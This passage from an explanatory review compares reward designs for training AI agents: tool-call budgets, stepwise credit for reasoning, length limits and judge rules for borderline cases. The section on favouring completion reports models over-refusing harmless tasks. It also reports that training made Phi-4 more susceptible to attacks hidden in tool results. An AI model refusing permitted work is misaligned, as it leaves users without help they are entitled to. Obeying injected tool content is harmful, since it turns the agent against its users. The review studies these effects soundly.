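Here n is the number of calls the model makes, and B is its budget, which is 1.5 times the number of required calls, rounded up. A task that requires four calls has a budget of six. A seventh call gives R_eff = −0.083, which lowers the total reward by 0.0125 after weighting. Missing one of the four required calls lowers the total by at least 0.125 through the coverage term, which is ten times as much.

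The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B without the efficiency term, and with a budget that had no slack. They compared the versions on three tool-use benchmarks.

| Efficiency term | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty for every call beyond the required number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The strict budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, which is consistent with overcorrection. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that harder tasks can require exploratory calls missing from the reference solution. But the comparison covers only one model. The BFCL score also changed by 6.4 points when they used a different model to generate the training data, so part of the gap may be chance.

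Slack lets the agent use the two unpenalized calls for pointless repeats. The method also requires knowing how many calls each training task needs. The simulated services provided that number, but a developer rarely has it for a new bug. The efficiency term corrects rewards that ignore the number of calls, and the researchers tested it on tool calls.

### A price that depends on the task

*CARE-PO* penalizes every call, including those within the budget. It first analyzed 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA. A judge model labelled a call removable if the agent could have left it out or merged it with a neighbouring call. By this measure, 82.8% of the runs contained removable calls, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. Among the runs with removable calls, 63.4% contained repeats, and 68.1% of the runs with repeats ended in a wrong answer.

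The 68.0% figure probably includes some checks that were worth running, because the judge, like Kim and colleagues' method, based its assessment on what the final answer needed.

To set the budgets, a language model reduced a successful run of each training task to its essential calls, before training began. A second prompt then checked whether the shorter run was feasible. The resulting budgets were three to five calls, compared with seven to twelve in the original runs. The cost of an attempt is

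u = S/B + (1 − C),

where S is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice, B is the budget, and C is the share of the required evidence that the agent found. A correct answer earns

1 + 0.5·tanh(γ·(1 − u)),

where γ sets the price of a call. The function tanh keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5.

If the budget is four calls, γ is 1 and the agent finds all the evidence, a correct answer scores 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four, 0.77 after six and 0.62 after eight. A correct guess without any calls also scores 1.00, because the missing evidence counts as a full budget of calls. A wrong answer scores at most 0.45, so an agent cannot score higher by giving up early than by succeeding slowly.

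This penalty leaves little room for checks. Near a budget of four, one more call lowers the score by about 0.125. A check that finds no new evidence must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 12.5 percentage points to make up for that. In the three-check example, the first check catches a bug 16% of the time and might meet this threshold. The second catches one about 4% of the time and would not, although it is worth running.

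Penalizing tool calls can also lead an agent to stop using tools. If none of its attempts at a task make any calls, training has no differences in call count to compare. *CARE-PO* therefore adds the known successful run to each group of eight attempts. When the agent's attempts mostly fail, this run scores above the group's average, and training moves the agent toward it. When the attempts succeed with fewer calls, the run scores below average and has no direct effect on the agent.

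The researchers compared CARE-PO with OTC-PO, an earlier method that measures efficiency against the shortest correct attempt in the group. Of the three model sizes trained with OTC-PO, only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, collapsed, falling to 0.01 tool calls per attempt. None of the models trained with CARE-PO collapsed.

Training penalized each tool call more heavily when the prompt asked for low effort, so a user of the trained model can choose low or high effort in the prompt.

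| Model size | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% correct, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2% correct, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3% correct, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter model a call budget in its prompt, it still made 8.5 calls and its accuracy fell to 35.4%.

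Some of the savings came from dropping useful calls. The judge labelled 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model dropped at low effort as necessary, about one per question. The model's accuracy hardly changed on GAIA, but it fell on four sets of mostly two-step questions, which had fewer unnecessary calls to remove. On 2Wiki, one of the four, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The other two model sizes had no significant losses at low effort.

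*CARE-PO* corrects both ignored costs and exact repeats. It needs a successful run and a checkable answer for each training task. Its tests covered tool calls used to answer questions.

### Credit only for new progress

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, address repetition directly by giving a step credit only if it goes beyond everything before it. They divide a model's reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step k, they measure ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the known correct answer. The credit for the step is

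Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − the highest earlier ℓ).

If ℓ starts at −3 and then moves to −2, −2.5, −2 and −1, the four steps receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The third step gets no reward because it only recovers what the second lost. Potential-based shaping would instead penalize the second step and reward the third.

The same idea applies to the three-check example. Suppose the edit has no bug and the agent correctly updates its confidence after each pass, from 80% to 95.2%, then to 99.0% and 99.8%. The three checks raise the log-probability by 0.174, 0.039 and 0.008, and a rerun of the first test raises it by exactly 0. A judge using this measure would therefore give the three checks different scores.

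However, the measure does not account for the stakes. The gains are the same whether a missed bug takes 60 minutes or 600 to fix, so the developer still has to compare them with the value of avoiding a mistake. The measure also relies on the model's own confidence, which could rise after a repeat that adds no information.

Li and colleagues combine this credit with a penalty for excess length. If a correct answer has length L, and the median length of correct answers to the same problem is M, the penalty is (L − M)/M when L is greater than M and zero otherwise. They assign most of this penalty to steps that contribute little to the answer. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several versions of the reward and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

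| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 | 26.7% |
| No length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 | 32.5% |
| The same penalty for every step | 49.1% | 2,250 | 25.2% |
| Excess length charged evenly to all steps | 53.4% | 4,676 | 32.9% |
| Excess length charged mainly to steps with little gain | 53.4% | 3,486 | 33.9% |

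Penalizing every step equally produced the shortest answers but the lowest accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Penalizing only excess length avoided this loss, and directing that penalty at the least useful steps cut another quarter of the tokens without lowering average accuracy. Even with this targeting, accuracy on the hardest problems fell sharply when the step rewards had more than about 0.4 times the weight of the reward for correct answers.

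The method corrects both the credit given for repetition and the failure to account for length. It needs the correct answer to every training problem, and the tests covered only reasoning text.

### When a limit changes how the model divides its work

A hard limit on length can change what counts as a step. In *ExpRL* (2026), Xiang, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on difficult mathematics problems with an LLM judge that could see a reference solution. In one version, the judge scored the reasoning after each step. The reward for each step after the first was the change in score, so a step earned credit only for improvement. The model marked its steps with headings, and any answer longer than 16,384 tokens received no reward.

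Answers grew longer during training, then became much shorter once they began to hit the limit. Before training, 98.3% of answers had at least one heading, and most had several. After training, many had only one or none. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limit, because a training run without it kept a much broader range of step counts. That run used a different version of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the limit's effect.

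A model can use fewer headings and still reason carefully. The trained model checked and corrected itself more often than the original, and its accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 51.5% to 57.5%. However, the limit damaged the step-by-step reward. The first step receives its own score minus the score of the complete answer, so an answer with a single step receives zero, whether it is good or bad.

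A limit on a coding agent could have a similar effect if the agent combined several edits and a test run into one command. The agent would look more efficient by step count, but the judge would have to rate a larger, less familiar action. The limit in *ExpRL* corrects unlimited growth in length and needs no information about the task. The evidence about step counts comes from reasoning text.

### Favouring completion in borderline cases

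Overcaution needs a different correction, since an agent that refuses or asks permission may write very little. A developer could tell the judge to favour completing the task in borderline cases. In the earlier example, a mistake takes 60 minutes to repair and asking first takes 10, so acting and asking take equal time on average when the risk of a mistake is 1 in 6. If the risk is 1 in 5, acting without asking takes only 2 minutes longer on average.

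If a mistake takes 600 minutes to repair, the same choice loses 110 minutes. The instruction should therefore define a borderline case by expected loss, not risk alone. The judge would need to know roughly how long a repair would take and how long a delay would last.

Such an instruction can have a strong effect when the judge compares attempts. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared every pair among four attempts at a task, giving 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose two attempts finish the task, two stop to ask, and the judge considers every pair a tie. Each attempt earns 1.5 points. If the judge instead breaks ties in favour of completion, the attempts that finish earn 2.5 points and the others earn 0.5, so a borderline preference affects training as if it were a clear one.

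Agarwal and colleagues had their judge choose the safer and more appropriate attempt, so their results do not isolate the effect of a rule for borderline cases. They do show that comparing whole runs can reduce overcaution. After training, Phi-4 refused 19% of harmless tasks, down from 43%. But its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, and the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results rose from 28% to 39%.

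The same training made Qwen3-4B-Thinking more cautious in one respect, raising its refusals of harmless tasks from 13% to 23%. A developer would therefore have to measure how cautious each model is before training and test the model on both safe and risky tasks. These experiments involved tool calls, but they counted outright refusals, not unnecessary checks or requests for confirmation.

### Applying the corrections to edits

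None of these papers tested a correction on edits to existing code. The length of a developer's patch could serve as a limit, but a good alternative fix may be longer. Rubric items on scope can discourage unrequested changes without anyone having to run the code, though they may also penalize a change a maintainer would welcome.

Goel and colleagues' removal procedure could make a length penalty more precise. A training program could deduct points only for blocks whose removal makes no difference, so a 400-line patch in which every block is needed would lose none. The training program would have to check more than the existing tests, because they can still pass after the removal of a block that affects the code's behaviour. Tests added by the patch would need a separate measure, such as whether they catch deliberately inserted faults.

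This procedure works for a finished patch but not for every intermediate step. If an agent writes a helper function in one edit and calls it in the next, removing the function after the first edit changes nothing. Counting the function as unnecessary at that point would punish the agent for preparing the fix, so a judge that approves single steps still has to predict whether the agent will use it.
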